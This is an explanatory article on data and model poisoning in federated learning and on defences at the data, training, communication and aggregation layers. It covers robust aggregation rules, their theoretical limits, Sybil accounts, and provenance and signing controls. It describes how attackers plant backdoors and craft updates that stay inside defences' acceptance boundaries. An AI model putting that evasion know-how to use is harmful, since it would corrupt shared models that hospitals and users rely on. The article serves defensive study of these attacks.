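# Defending distributed learning against poisoning across data, communication and aggregation

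## How does distributed training work, and where can poison enter?

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. In a data centre, a single operator owns the computers and can inspect all the data. Federated learning is used when nobody is allowed to pool the data. Each participant, or client, keeps its own examples and sends a central server only the changes those examples would make to a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists uses including Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank. Hospitals have also adopted the method for medical images.

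Keeping the server away from the data protects privacy but makes a dishonest participant harder to catch. To damage the shared model or plant something in it, a participant can corrupt the examples, the training or the resulting message, and nobody else has the originals to compare. Researchers call this poisoning. In *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023) consider federated learning more exposed to poisoning than centralised training because participants cannot see one another's data or training.

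### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round of training into five steps. The server selects some clients; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The server sends them a training program and the current model, a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client runs the program on its own examples to calculate changes to the parameters. The server combines these changes, applies the result to the shared model, and starts the next round. A typical phone application involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

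The standard way to combine the clients' work is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced together with the name of the field. In round $t$ every selected client starts from the shared parameters $w_t$. It takes a small batch $b$ of its examples and computes the gradient $\nabla \ell(w;b)$, the direction in which the model's error on that batch grows fastest. Then it takes a step the other way, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\nabla \ell(w;b)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. After one or more passes through its data, client $k$ has its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server averages the versions:

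$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}=w_t+\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients selected for the round, $n_k$ is the number of examples that client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total for all the selected clients. The client's update is the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. A client with 600 examples counts twice as much as a client with 300. Only the client can count its own examples, so it can gain influence by exaggerating $n_k$. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), includes clients that train on a small dataset but claim to have a large one, in this case to collect rewards.

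### One client against nine

Suppose the model has a single parameter and ten clients hold the same number of examples. Nine of them train honestly and each send an update of 1, while the tenth sends −9. The mean is (9 × 1 − 9) / 10 = 0, so the tenth client's update cancels the other nine and the parameter does not change.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, a single participant can set the result to any value. With ten equally weighted clients, the attacker sends ten times the result it wants, minus the sum of the other nine updates. If those nine are all 1, an update of −19 turns the average to −1. The proof concerns worker machines in a data centre and uses "Byzantine" in its usual distributed-computing sense, for a machine that may send anything, through malice or malfunction.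 It also assumes the attacker knows what everyone else has sent. A less informed attacker has to guess, though even a poor guess would do a good deal of damage in this example. The obvious remedy is a robust aggregation rule, such as taking the median, which here would return 1.

### Kinds of poisoning

An update of −9 is an example of model poisoning, in which the attacker ignores the training program and writes the update directly. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples or labels and lets the program run as intended. In an example from Liang and colleagues, an attacker relabels some clients' images of a handwritten "1" as "7". The clients run the training program correctly, but the model learns from the false labels to read a 1 as a 7.

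Data poisoning affects the model only through the update, so Avent and colleagues treat it as a special case of model poisoning. They conjectured that model poisoning is strictly stronger, but knew of no formal proof. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. Poisoned training data cannot change that, but a forged update can contain any number.

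The stronger attack needs more access, since the attacker has to break into the device. Shejwalkar and colleagues, a team from the University of Massachusetts and Google, tried to estimate how much access is realistic. Some published attacks assume that a quarter of the clients are hostile; for Gboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. They put the plausible share at no more than 0.1 per cent for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning, then measured what attacks on overall accuracy do to plain averaging at those levels:

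| Benchmark | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this "highly robust". That seems generous for the last column, where one compromised client in ten thousand lowered the FEMNIST model's accuracy by ten points. Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe a fall from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 as significant for a production system. The figures do count against the claim, common in earlier work, that averaging cannot converge with even one compromised client. If a server draws 50 clients a round and one in ten thousand is compromised, an attacker is present in only about one round in 200, and the honest rounds in between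 presumably repair much of the harm. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, also cites measurements in which averaging diluted mislabelled data enough to make it largely ineffective.

Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy in general. A targeted attack makes the model fail on one class or a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger. In an example from Avent and colleagues, an attacker adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars and labels them as birds; the trained model then classifies any green car with the mark as a bird. Researchers classify backdoors differently. Avent and colleagues use "backdoor" and "targeted" as synonyms, while Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, place backdoors under data poisoning and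 add a hybrid category for attackers who also manipulate the update. A backdoor is defined by its effect, and an attacker can plant one through the data, the update or both.

Whether anyone notices an attack depends largely on the attacker's aim. A backdoored model performs normally on ordinary tests. An untargeted attack can also go unnoticed because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, a provider whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy often has no way of knowing that it could have reached 85.

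### From a recorded example to the new model

The path of a single update is easy to follow in a hospital network. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that linked one site in the United Kingdom with one in Thailand to train a chest X-ray classifier. The demonstration used synthetic data, but an update computed from real patients' X-rays would take the same route.

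The X-ray starts in the hospital's archive, with a label describing what it shows. Anyone who can write to the archive can change the image or the label, and only people at the hospital are in a position to notice, though even they may miss it. During the platform's development, a faulty preprocessing step accidentally fed the model sideways radiographs. Every reported metric fell, but no error message appeared. An attacker would take more care to keep the metrics from falling.

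Next, a computer at the hospital trains the model on the X-ray and the site's other images. Whoever controls that computer can change the learning rate, the number of passes over the data or the quantity that training minimises, or can replace the result with a made-up update. The server cannot determine from the update alone how it was computed. On this platform the site also sends patient counts, performance figures and execution logs, but these come from the same computer, so an intruder who can forge the update can forge them too.

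The update then crosses a network. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, describe a "middleman" who replaces or alters messages between clients and server. The model sent to the clients is as exposed as the update they send back. If both ends authenticate their messages, the receiver can detect a change made in transit, but authentication doesn't protect against an update that was already poisoned when the hospital sent it.

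The server averages the update with the others. A malicious operator, or an intruder on the server, can write whatever model they want without poisoning any clients. The clients would struggle to detect this because they receive only the new model, not the updates behind it. An honest server is in the best position on the path to spot poisoning, because it can compare all the updates. It cannot do this under secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only their sum. The model can still be checked after training. Avent and colleagues describe manual quality checks, live comparison with the previous model, and release to a few users at a time. These can all catch a visible loss of accuracy but are much less likely to catch a backdoor.

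Each point on this path where somebody can tamper is also a point where a defence can act, which makes it a defence layer.

| Layer | What the attacker needs | What the defender can see |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Write access to a client's examples or labels | The client can inspect everything; the server has only the client's word for what the data are |
| Local training | Control of the client's software or device | The finished update, but not how it came about |
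| Communication | A position on the network between client and server | Whether a message changed on the way, if both ends authenticate; not whether its content was honest |
| Aggregation | A client whose updates the server accepts, or control of the server itself | All the updates side by side, or only their sum under secure aggregation; clients see only the new model |

Poison that enters at one stage in this table carries through to the stages below it. A false label in the hospital's data produces a misleading update, which a secure connection delivers intact to the server. The evidence of the error stays in the hospital's archive.

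### Why an honest client can look like an attacker

Comparing updates is not simple, because honest clients don't always send similar ones. Their updates would be roughly similar if all the examples had been shuffled and dealt out at random, but real data are uneven. A phone's data reflect its owner's language and habits, and a children's hospital sees different patients from a cancer clinic. The papers call such data non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed". McMahan and colleagues define the condition using the error $F_k(w)$ of a model $w$ on client $k$'s data and its error $f(w)$ on everyone's data. When the data are uneven, $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$.

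The researchers tested an extreme case with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so most clients had images of only two digits. Federated averaging still worked, but a network that needed about 20 rounds to reach 99 per cent accuracy on shuffled data needed more than 200 on the sorted data. Uneven data does not always slow training. When they divided Shakespeare's plays by speaking role, a model that predicts the next character reached its target in 41 rounds, compared with 192 when the text was divided evenly, perhaps because a few roles have very many lines.

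Defence is difficult because unusual and hostile updates can look the same. A client that holds only 1s and 7s pushes the model towards those two answers and away from the other eight, much as a saboteur might. In the earlier example, nine of the ten clients might send 1 while the tenth, a clinic with unusual patients, honestly sends −2. A server that discards the −2 loses its only information about those patients without stopping any attack. Blanchard and colleagues list biased data, along with stalled processes, among the practical causes of Byzantine failure.

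Differences among honest clients also make real attacks harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that keep a forged update no farther from the honest ones than the honest ones are from each other. The more the honest updates differ, the more harm an attacker can do within that limit. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes more generally that a malicious update can degrade the model even when its values, distances and direction are plausible.

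### A few hospitals or millions of phones

How much influence one bad client has depends on how many clients there are. Avent and colleagues distinguish federations of organisations, which typically have 2 to 100 members, from federations of devices, which can have up to ten billion. An organisation has a known identity and usually takes part in every round, so an attacker inside it can act continuously and adapt. It may also have a lot of weight. In a two-site federation like the one Garcia-Dias and colleagues ran, each site contributes half the average if their datasets are the same size. They also mention a German network, RACOON, that reaches all 38 university clinics, though the detailed report of real training covers six. A single phone has almost no weight and will probably take part only once. The server keeps no history of it, which makes it hard to tell many real users from one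 attacker posing as many (a Sybil attack).

Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective when organisations train a model together, even against plain averaging. They also think model poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk in this setting, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. Their experiments could not test this second claim, which is a judgement about motives and security practice.

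Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Google now trains Gboard models on its own servers, using training examples that phones upload in encrypted form. The training runs inside trusted execution environments, which are parts of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine. Because a phone no longer computes an update, its owner cannot forge one, but can still supply false examples. Google's operators cannot read the uploads, and only programs that Google has published in advance can decrypt them, so any search for poisoned examples would have to be part of such a program.

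## Why is a robust aggregation rule not enough?

A server that sees every update can replace averaging with a robust aggregation rule, such as the median, which limits how far an outlier can pull the result. These rules work well against crude attacks like the forged −9 in the earlier example. They work less well when clients have uneven data, because an honest client with rare data also sends outlying updates.

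### How the rules work

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes three rules that compare the clients' updates with one another. Suppose $N$ clients send updates $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_N$ and $f$ of the clients are hostile. With the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the $N$ values of each parameter and keeps the middle one. If $f < N/2$, the middle value lies within the range of the honest clients' values.

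With the trimmed mean, the server sorts the values of each parameter in the same way, drops the $b$ smallest and the $b$ largest, and averages the rest:

$$\frac{1}{N-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{N-b}x_{(i)}$$

where $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(N)}$ are the sorted values. The rule is safe only if $b$ is at least $f$, and $b$ has to stay below $N/2$, so it too can withstand anything short of half. But the server has to guess $f$, and a high guess throws away honest values.

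Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, treats each update as a point in space and looks for one with close neighbours. Each update gets a score

$$s_k=\sum_{i\in\Gamma_k}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_k\rVert^2$$

where $\Gamma_k$ contains the $N-f-2$ other updates nearest to $\Delta_k$. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and ignores all the others. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee requires $2f+2<N$, which allows three hostile clients in ten.

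Norm clipping keeps every client's update but shortens any that is longer than a limit $\tau$. The server multiplies each update $\Delta_k$ by $\min(1,\tau/\lVert\Delta_k\rVert)$ and then averages the results. The $f$ hostile clients among $N$ can then add at most $f\tau/N$ to the average in any direction. The possible harm therefore rises steadily with $\tau$ and with the share of attackers, with no share at which the rule suddenly fails. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) includes a variant called centred clipping in its comparison of defences. In this variant, the server measures length from a running average of past updates instead of from zero.

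Cao and colleagues' own rule, FLTrust, uses a reference from outside the group of clients. The service provider collects a small clean dataset, the root dataset, and the server trains on it to compute an update $\Delta_0$ of its own. Each client then gets a trust score $T_k=\max(0,\cos(\Delta_k,\Delta_0))$, which is 1 if its update points the same way as the server's and 0 if it points sideways or backwards. The server rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and takes the average weighted by trust:

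$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\sum_k T_k}\sum_k T_k\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k$$

Because the server no longer relies on the majority, the defence can work even when hostile clients outnumber honest ones. Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with fewer than 100 root examples and with 40 to 60 per cent of clients running attacks designed against it. The resulting models were as accurate as those trained by plain averaging without an attack. But the root data have to resemble the clients' data as a whole, and the provider has to know what the clients' overall data look like.

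All of these limits apply to the clients in a single round, so a server that samples clients at random can exceed them by chance.

### Ten clients, two of them unusual

Uneven data changes the earlier example of a model with one parameter and ten clients. Seven clients now have common data and send 1, two clinics with rare patients send 5, and an attacker sends −11. The server should recover the average of the nine honest updates, which is 17/9, or about 1.89.

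| Rule | Result | Hostile clients it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.6 | None |
| Median | 1 | Fewer than half |
| Mean trimmed by one at each end | 1.5 | One |
| Mean trimmed by two at each end | 1 | Two |
| Krum, set for one attacker | 1 | One at this setting, three at most |
| Norm clipping with the best possible limit | 1.2 | No fixed number |
| FLTrust | The server's own update | 40–60% in tests |

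All the rules that compare or clip updates improve on the plain mean but fall well short of 1.89. The median and Krum return the same values they would without the two clinics. Trimming one value from each end comes closest, because it removes the attacker and only one of the clinics. A server that allows for two attackers trims two values from each end and removes both clinics. With norm clipping, the best limit is 5, which leaves the clinics' updates unchanged and shortens the attacker's to −5. A lower limit shrinks the clinics' contribution, and a higher one gives the attacker more influence.

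With a single parameter, an update can point only up or down, so under FLTrust every client that agrees with the server's direction ends up with the server's exact value. If the root dataset contains only common cases, the result is 1. If it represents all the patients fairly, the result is 1.89, but then the provider has already solved the problem of finding rare patients. In a model with millions of parameters, the clients contribute much more to the result, though a clinic whose patients are missing from the root data would probably still receive a low trust score.

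In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of filtering in general, arguing that rules with fixed thresholds discard many useful updates when clients' data differ. They also describe defences that always sort the updates into two groups and keep the larger one, so some honest clients' updates are discarded even in a round with no attack. Their remedy requires the server to know at least two clients that are certainly honest and to judge the others by them.

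A cleverer formula would not remove the difficulty, because the ten numbers do not reveal who is hostile. Suppose the two 5s were forgeries and the −11 came from a hospital with very unusual patients. The honest mean would then be (7 − 11)/8 = −0.5, yet the server would have received the same ten numbers and would return the same answer. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, use an argument of this kind to prove a limit on every possible rule. They measure a rule by the smallest $\rho$ for which

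$$\lVert \text{result}-\bar\Delta\rVert\le\rho\,\max_{k\ \text{honest}}\lVert\Delta_k-\bar\Delta\rVert$$

always holds, where $\bar\Delta$ is the honest mean. The error a rule may make is therefore proportional to the honest spread, the distance from the honest mean to the honest client farthest from it. If a share $\delta$ of the clients is hostile, no rule can have a $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$, or below 1 once that fraction exceeds 1. At half or more, no rule has a guarantee at all.

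For one attacker in ten, the limit is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 times the honest spread. In the example that spread is 5 − 1.89 = 3.11, so the limit is 0.39, which happens to equal the error of the mean trimmed by one. Some rule might have a smaller error on these particular numbers, but no rule can guarantee an error below the limit on every set of numbers.

### Attacks that stay within the honest range

An attacker facing the trimmed mean gains nothing from sending −11. If it had sent 1, the server would have removed one of the 1s and one of the 5s, and the result would still have been 1.5. Inspecting the updates could not have exposed the attacker then, since seven honest clients also sent 1. By sending 5, it could have raised the result to 2. The attacker's influence is small in this case. The same rule would return 1.57 with the nine honest clients alone, so most of the shortfall from their mean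 comes from the rule. The attacker's influence grows with the number of attackers and the spread of the honest updates.

A small push also matters more over a whole training run than in one round, because an attacker can push in the same direction every time, while the random errors of honest clients differ from round to round and partly cancel out.

Krum is particularly vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, because it adopts a single update whole. In tests with handwritten digits, Cao and colleagues found that an attack fitted to Krum raised the error of a model trained with it from 10 per cent to 90. Attackers do not always need to know the rule, either. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhao, Shi and colleagues, argues that all the usual defences draw some boundary around the updates they accept, and either exclude updates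 outside it or give them less weight. An attacker can then shift the model over many rounds with updates just inside the boundary. The paper reports a serious threat to all kinds of boundary, based on tests against plain averaging and twelve defences on three image datasets.

Attackers may work together, but keeping many hijacked phones in contact would be difficult and conspicuous. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) therefore tested attackers that never communicate. Each hijacked device sees only its own data and the series of shared models that the server sends out, and keeps its updates within the range that honest ones would plausibly occupy. Across six datasets, the attack got past five robust aggregation rules and three other defences. It still requires malware on many devices, and attack papers often assume shares of hostile clients that may never occur in real systems.

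Mouri and colleagues found that a trusted root dataset helped the server, but they object that it breaks a basic principle of federated learning, that the server holds no client data. The objection seems weaker if the provider can gather a hundred examples of its own, as FLTrust requires, than if the examples must come from clients' private records.

Attackers can also change their behaviour during training, for example by acting honestly in some rounds to earn trust. Yue and colleagues tested defences without telling the server how many attackers there were or what methods they used, and found that at least one attack defeated each defence. Many defences that are presented as assuming nothing about the attacker rely on a hidden assumption. For instance, a test based on the length of updates works only if the attacker changes the length. Their own defence switches between rules as training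 proceeds, which improved average performance and avoided the worst failures. They also present a new attack that does 5 to 15 per cent more damage than earlier ones and remains effective against the switching defence.

FLTrust's root data and *EnCAgg*'s known honest clients both give the server information it could not infer from the updates. The server can also benefit from knowing what an attacker cannot do.

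### When the plain average does better

Peng and colleagues studied attackers who can only change labels. These clients run the training program correctly on real examples, but any number of the labels may be false. Their example is an email system in which some users mark spam as legitimate to mislead the filter. They proved that the plain mean can be more robust against this weaker attack than rules designed for robustness, when the data is sufficiently uneven.

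In the proof, let $\xi$ be the greatest distance between an honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient, so that a large $\xi$ means very uneven data. Let $A$ be the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the same average. The error is the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient, which is zero once no small change to the model would reduce their combined loss. After many rounds, the remaining error is of order $\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule and $\delta^2A^2$ for the plain mean. The paper also proves that any method that cannot tell who is honest must, in the worst case, leave an error of at least order $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$. If $A$ is at most a constant multiple of $\xi$, the plain mean therefore achieves the best order of error that any such method can guarantee.

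In the ten-client example, the error of the plain mean is the attacker's distance from the honest mean, 1.89, divided by ten. If the attacker sends −11, that distance is 12.89 and the error is 1.29. Suppose instead that the attacker has to stay as close to the honest mean as the most unusual clinic, which is 3.11 away. The lowest number it can send is then −1.22, which makes the plain mean 1.58. This is closer to the honest mean than the trimmed mean (1.5) or the median (1). Trimming one value would be more accurate than the plain mean only if the attacker could go below −2, and the median only if it could go below −7.

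False labels impose such a limit in some models. One is softmax regression, a simple classifier that multiplies an example's features, such as the brightness of its pixels, by learned weights and turns the results into probabilities. For an example with features $a$, the part of the gradient that belongs to class $c$ is $-a\,(y_c-p_c)$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability and $y_c$ is 1 if the label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. A false label moves the 1 to a different class but doesn't change $a$, so the gradient's length never exceeds twice the length of $a$. Peng and colleagues show that $A$ is at most of the same order as $\xi$ if no feature is negative and each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has. They also measured the two distances for neural networks and found them close when the data were that uneven.

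The proof also assumes that the loss has a lower bound, that its gradient changes smoothly, and that gradients from single examples do not vary too much on any client, poisoned or honest. Under these conditions, and with very uneven data, the errors grow with the hostile share $\delta$ as follows. The last two columns leave out constants, which differ between rules, so they show how fast each error grows rather than its size.

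| Rule | Order of the error | $\delta$ = 10% | $\delta$ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.01 $\xi^2$ | 0.09 $\xi^2$ |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 $\xi^2$ | 0.56 $\xi^2$ |
| FABA, which drops the updates farthest from the mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 $\xi^2$ | 9 $\xi^2$ |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 0.10 $\xi^2$ | 0.30 $\xi^2$ |

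In the experiments, one client in ten had false labels, far more than the 0.1 per cent at which Shejwalkar and colleagues found that averaging held up. The poisoned client either reversed the digits, so that 0 became 9 and 1 became 8, or chose the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. With evenly shuffled data, every rule did well, though the plain mean was visibly the worst for softmax regression. With moderately uneven data, FABA and LFighter, a defence designed for false labels, were best or among the best in most tests. The plain mean did best only when each client held a single class. Even then it did worse than training without an attack, presumably in part because no honest client had the poisoned client's digit.

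The experiments also covered six levels of unevenness and proportions of false labels from none to all. The mean won at the highest level of unevenness whatever the proportion of false labels, and at the second-highest level unless every label on the poisoned client was false. Its win at the highest level with no false labels suggests that much of its advantage comes from keeping honest clients that the other rules throw out.

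The result is sound, but it concerns only overall accuracy on small image collections. It does not cover backdoors, for which attackers usually alter the inputs as well as the labels.

### Networks without a server

In some systems there is no server, and each participant exchanges models with a few neighbours and combines what it receives. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to this case. Its version of the plain mean uses weights that give every participant equal total influence, however many neighbours it has.

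A robust rule now has to work separately in every neighbourhood, and a few attackers can make up a large part of a small one. The global contamination rate, $\delta$, is the hostile share of the whole network, and the local contamination rate, $\delta_{\max}$, is the highest hostile share in any honest participant's neighbourhood. With very uneven data and false labels, the weighted mean has an error of order $\delta^2\xi^2$, while the best of a broad class of robust rules has an error of order $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$. In one test network, a single poisoned participant out of ten made up a third of some neighbourhoods, which makes the second expression about eleven times the first.

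The weighted mean can also outperform robust rules if removing the poisoned participants would split the network, or if the honest participants have few links and a high local contamination rate. A robust rule that ignores a poisoned participant also ignores the genuine information it passes on from others. With very uneven data, the weighted mean was best or among the best in tests on all three kinds of network. When the data were shuffled evenly, some robust rules outperformed it on the network where the poisoned participant made up a third of some neighbourhoods. The proofs assume that each participant computes exact gradients from all its data, but the experiments with larger models used small batches.

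### What the other layers have to guarantee

The best aggregation rule therefore depends on what the attacker can do before the update reaches the server. If clients can forge updates, $A$ has no limit and the plain mean gives no protection. If another safeguard makes clients run the training program as instructed, the attacker can only act through its data. Whether this limits $A$ depends on how freely the attacker can choose that data.

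*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker restricted to falsifying data can be almost as powerful as one that forges gradients. It considers personalised federated learning, in which each user has their own model and a penalty keeps it close to a shared one. The paper proves that if an attacker can steer the shared model to a particular target by forging gradients that converge to a fixed value, it can also get as close as it likes to that target by submitting false data and otherwise following the rules. The reverse also holds.

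In the proof, the attacker works out which personal model would honestly produce the forged gradient, then labels many examples as that model would. The learning method has to recover any user's preferred model, even a dishonest user's, from enough of that user's data. It therefore learns the attacker's chosen model, and the attacker's honestly computed gradient comes out close to the forgery.

This theorem makes poisoned data as powerful as forged updates, unlike the result about the plain mean, because the two papers give the attacker different freedoms. In Peng and colleagues' analysis, the attacker changes labels on a fixed set of examples, and each client's loss is an average over its examples, so having more examples gives a client no more influence. Farhadkhani and colleagues let the attacker invent the inputs as well, in any number, and they add up the losses, so a larger dataset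 has more influence. For linear regression, a single invented example is enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of users $N$ and its label in proportion to $N^2$, so a basic check for outliers could catch it. The attacker can avoid the check by sending about $N^2$ examples of ordinary size.

The equivalence requires convex losses, for which every local minimum is a global one, and a method that recovers each user's preferred model. Linear and logistic regression meet both conditions. Deep networks generally do not, because different parameters can compute the same function, although the theory can apply to the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed. An attack's success also depends on the penalty. Against ten honest users with 6,000 handwritten digits each, one attacker took over the shared model when the penalty grew with the square of the distance between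 the models, but failed when the penalty grew with the distance itself, which limits any one user's influence on the shared model.

If a client's whole dataset may be false, robust rules are worth having even against attackers who never forge an update. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for a broad class of loss functions, protection against arbitrary updates is not excessive when the danger is bad data. A trimmed mean combined with momentum, a running average of each client's past gradients, leaves an error of order $(f/n)\,\zeta^2/\mu$ under arbitrary updates. Here $f$ of the $n$ clients are attackers, $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest clients' data differ, and $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. No method of this type can guarantee a better order even when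 the attackers only poison data.

This is compatible with the plain mean's advantage because the 2024 paper puts no limit on $A$. In the bound $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$, a small $A$ favours the mean and a large one favours robust rules. The same paper also shows that the error grows with the unevenness of the data when a few clients have entirely false datasets, but not when every client has a few false examples. For the same total amount of false data, a few fully corrupted clients are therefore worse than scattered false examples when data are very uneven.

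A safeguard against forged updates still has value, because matching training guarantees for poisoned data and forged updates do not imply equal performance on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a model can change when a single honest training example changes. A model that depends heavily on individual examples tends to do worse on new data. For $n$ clients, $f$ of them hostile, the paper analyses a robust rule that averages the most mutually consistent group of $n-f$ updates. It proves that poisoned data add instability of order $f/(n-f)$, while forged updates add at least order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ once a third or more of the clients are hostile. With 15 clients, these expressions give 0.5 and 1 when five are hostile, and 0.88 and 2.65 when seven are.

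The difference arises because an attacker that forges updates can watch the messages during training and change course when it notices a small difference in them, whereas one that poisons data has to commit to a dataset in advance. In a simulation with 15 clients, forged updates did more harm than poisoned data at every number of attackers from one to seven. When fewer than a third of clients are attackers, the paper does not establish whether the gap is only a constant factor. It adds that neither earlier result rules out the gap it found with fixed datasets, because the 2022 equivalence concerns training without a robust rule and the 2024 comparison assumes honest clients draw fresh examples in every round.

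Boudou and colleagues suggest closing that gap with zero-knowledge proofs. A client could prove that its inputs lie within a permitted range and that its update follows from a dataset it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. Such a proof would limit how extreme the inputs could be and stop the attacker from reacting to other clients' messages. It would not show whether the data were true, so Boudou and colleagues recommend combining proofs with learning methods that tolerate false data. Choosing between the plain mean and a robust rule would still be difficult, because the choice depends on $\xi$ and $A$, and the server would need to know which clients are honest to measure either.

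## What can controls on data and participants stop before training begins?

The harm an attacker can do with bad data depends on how freely it can choose that data, and several controls limit this choice before training begins. An organiser can decide who may join. Inside each participating organisation, staff can record where every example came from, sign records at their source, restrict who may edit labels, freeze the dataset so that later changes can be detected, and screen the examples for signs of tampering. Most of these controls come from ordinary information security and work well against intruders, but they are much less effective against a dishonest participant because it operates most of them itself.

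### Who may take part

In a federation of hospitals, the organiser can check that each applicant exists, sign a contract with it and give it a digital certificate, a file that ties the applicant's name to a cryptographic key. The server then accepts only updates signed with a certified key. This keeps strangers out, and if an update turns out to be harmful, the organiser can identify and expel the sender. These controls don't protect against a member whose archive an intruder has altered or whose staff are dishonest.

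Phones are harder to vet because opening another account may be free, so one person can pose as many clients in a Sybil attack. Against 100 honest clients, an attacker with $m$ accounts controls $m/(100+m)$ of all clients, which is 20 per cent with 25 accounts and half with 100. Once the attacker controls half, no rule that only compares updates can guarantee protection.

Robust aggregation can make extra accounts more valuable to an attacker. Federated averaging weights clients by their number of examples, so an attacker gains no weight by splitting 600 examples among six accounts. A median weights all accounts equally, so the same split gives the attacker six values in the calculation instead of one. A server that uses federated averaging can limit exaggerated claims by capping the number of examples it credits to each account, but an attacker with a large dataset can then gain weight by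 splitting it among several accounts.

An organiser can make accounts harder to obtain by requiring a verified phone number, a waiting period or a key built into the phone's hardware. These requirements don't establish that a participant is honest, because someone whose malware runs on a thousand real phones has a thousand valid identities. A lasting identity also lets the server follow a user from round to round, which conflicts with the system's aim of protecting privacy.

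### Where the data came from and who labelled them

A data provenance record shows where each example came from and what has happened to it since. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends keeping this record in a signed ledger where users can add entries but not remove them. If a hospital crops or flips an X-ray for training, the new version gets its own entry.

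Such a ledger prevents anyone from secretly changing an example's recorded history. It is most useful after someone discovers a problem. If one scanner or annotator turns out to be unreliable, the hospital can find every example that scanner or annotator handled, remove them and train again. But if an entry is false when someone writes it, the ledger will preserve the error.

Digital signatures make false entries harder to create. A scanner can sign each image at capture with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who later gets into the archive can delete images but cannot forge the scanner's signature on new ones. The guidance recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises them sign the revision. Anyone who steals the secret key can still sign anything, and a scanner will also sign an X-ray filed under the wrong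 patient's name.

A person usually adds the label later. A hospital can let radiologists write labels and give everyone else read-only access, which stops an outsider or a junior colleague from changing "pneumonia" to "healthy". This does not stop a careless radiologist or someone using a radiologist's password, though a second independent reading would catch some of these errors. This control hardly exists on phones. In Peng and colleagues' spam example, the users who mislabel messages are the people entitled to label them.

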